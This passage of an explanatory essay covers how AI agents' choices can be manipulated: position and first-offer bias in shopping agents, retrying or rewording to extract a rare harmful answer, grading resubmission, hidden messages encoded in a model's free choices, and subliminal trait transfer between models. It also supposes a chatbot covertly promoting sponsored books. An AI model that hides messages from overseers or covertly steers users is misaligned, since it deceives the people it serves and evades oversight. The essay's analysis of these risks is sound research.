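Restaurants care more about changing a chatbot's suggestions than about predicting them. Experiments on AI agents that shop for people show several ways to change an AI's choices.

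In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions at random and recorded what three models bought. From these purchases, they estimated how often each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical. An even spread would give each position 12.5%. By these estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the bottom-right product 4.5% of the time and the second product in the top row about 27% of the time, and GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product about 37% of the time.

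Position affected the models' choices even when the options were not tied. For both models, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect, which persisted when they read a plain list instead of a web page. An update to a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Newer models may therefore favour quite different positions, so sellers would have to keep testing them.

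Sellers can also change the wording of their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but the average gain in market share was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. The largest gain was 23.6 points.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes another simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents negotiate with businesses' agents. When three identical businesses differed only in their position in the search results, the leading models chose almost evenly among them. But the agents took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues point out that businesses would then gain more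 from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

Taking the first acceptable offer saves time and is a reasonable way to break a tie, but an agent that does not wait for the other offers cannot know whether they tie. It could instead wait for a set period, list every offer that meets the requirements, and pick one at random. An offer's position, speed and wording would then not affect its chance of being picked from the list.

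Sellers could exploit an even draw by registering under several names. If one of four restaurants registers under two extra names, it has three of the six listings and gets half the suggestions instead of a quarter. An even draw over everything acceptable also removes the incentive to be better than acceptable. If the limit is $20 a head, a restaurant that cuts its price from $19 to $15 gains no customers. The agent should therefore compare price and quality first, draw only among the offers that still tie, and count each owner once.

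Other policies can also be manipulated. If the AI chooses alphabetically, a restaurant can change its name to move up the list. If the AI chooses the option with the top score, a seller can benefit from any edit that raises the score slightly, even if the product is no better. The base model's proportions are harder to change quickly, because they reflect text that already exists, but a restaurant could fill the web with praise for itself before developers train the next model.

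### Repeated attempts

Randomness also gives people a reason to try again. If each independent try has a probability ε of producing an unacceptable output, the chance of getting at least one in n tries is:

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If a policy leaves a probability of ε = 0.1% outside the acceptable set, the chance of getting at least one unacceptable answer is about 1% after ten tries and 63% after 1,000. For a given number of tries, this chance depends only on ε, however the policy divides the rest among acceptable answers. In the dinner example, the softmax policy at τ = 0.1 names the closed restaurant about once in 88,000 tries, which gives an 11% chance of naming it at least once in 10,000. The KL-regularised policy with β = 1 gives it a probability of nearly 4%, so the chance reaches 63% after only 25 tries. An exactly even spread over A to D never names it. Retrying also weakens a quantilizer's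 protection, because its limit on harm applies to each draw separately.

Ordinary tests can miss such risks because they usually sample one answer per question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, across 313 harmful requests, repeated sampling produced a harmful answer to significantly more of them than a single sample did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how developers can use the highest failure probabilities in a small test to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

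If a policy always gives the same answer to the same request, people gain nothing by repeating the request, but they can still reword it. If the fixed answer is unacceptable for one wording in 1,000, someone who tries 1,000 unrelated wordings has the same 63% chance of finding one that gets an unacceptable answer, and that wording will then work every time.

Users can also retry until they get the acceptable answer they prefer. This is harmless when they want another restaurant suggestion, but not when the answer is meant to be an impartial judgment. Suppose any mark from 70 to 74 would be fair for a student's essay, and an AI grader spreads its marks evenly over the five. A student who submits the essay once can expect 72 on average. A student who submits it five times and keeps the best mark can expect about 73.6, and has a 67% chance of getting 74. The grader can prevent this by choosing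 the mark with a fixed rule, or by drawing one mark at random for each essay, recording it, and reusing it if the essay is resubmitted.

### The information in a free choice

A system's choice among N acceptable outputs can reveal up to log₂ N bits about whatever determined the choice. That is up to 2 bits for a choice among four restaurants and 10 bits for one among 1,024 equally good replies. In principle, a system could use this freedom to hide messages in ordinary-looking output. If a random number generator makes the choice, the output has just as much entropy but reveals nothing about the model.

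A model's choices can also carry information that nobody meant to send. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which one model's traits pass to another through apparently unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
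2. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Many continuations of a random list of numbers are equally acceptable, so the teacher's preference can affect which one it writes without making any reply wrong, and a person reading the lists would see only numbers.

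The effect is fragile, at least in models whose weights are public. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. It also depended on context. After one student model was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model, about 50% of its answers mentioned wolves when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but only 13% did when it had none. Llama 3.1 models showed no effect.

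The effect may not be just an artifact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it most consistently in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. The effect may not require similar models either. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which training data of concise answers passed biases between different families of models, and none of the defences tested reliably detected them.

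A teacher model can pass on a preference even when its choices are fixed. A preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely number, while a preference for eagles transferred better when the teacher chose more randomly. Nief and colleagues note that a nearly uniform choice would carry no signal. To prevent the transfer, the choice would have to be even in every context, not just overall.

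### Which policy resists whom

The policies protect against different people, as the table shows for the dinner example.

| Policy | Developer favours a sponsor | Outsider predicts the choice | Restaurant tries to get more suggestions | User repeats the same request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published alphabetical rule | Easy to detect | No protection | Can change its name | Gets the same answer |
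| Take the top score | Can hide in a small bonus | Little protection | Can make small edits | Gets the same answer |
| Even spread | Prevented for names, but not for descriptions | Best protection if stakes are equal | Can register extra names | Can soon get any of the four |
| Base proportions, E removed | Prevented for names if the reference is trustworthy | Weak protection | Can influence future training data | Can soon get A, but rarely D |

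No policy is best against every kind of manipulation, so the choice depends on who has the most to gain. Choosing evenly or nearly evenly at random is most useful in inspections and other contests with an opponent. Someone who wants AI systems to randomise only where a settled preference is dangerous could reasonably include such contests. For marks and other official judgments, the greater risk is usually that someone will keep asking until they get the result they want, so a fixed answer or a single recorded draw is safer.

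It is less clear whether an even spread protects users from a developer who wants to steer them. Researchers could test this by repeating the book experiment with three versions of a chatbot that covertly promotes sponsored books. In the first, the chatbot would choose and describe the recommended book. In the second, a random number generator would choose among the suitable books and the chatbot would describe them. In the third, the generator would choose and the chatbot would show only neutral descriptions. If random choice alone cut the share of people choosing sponsored books from about 41% to close to 20%, an even spread would be a good safeguard. If the share fell only with neutral descriptions, developers and regulators should focus on wording. Distinguishing a 25% share from a 20% share would take about 1,100 people per version.

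To test shopping agents, researchers could give simulated sellers a fixed budget to spend on faster replies, rewritten descriptions, extra listings or lower prices. Over many rounds, the sellers would learn what brought in the most customers under each policy. The policy most resistant to manipulation would be the one under which sellers spent the most on lowering prices.
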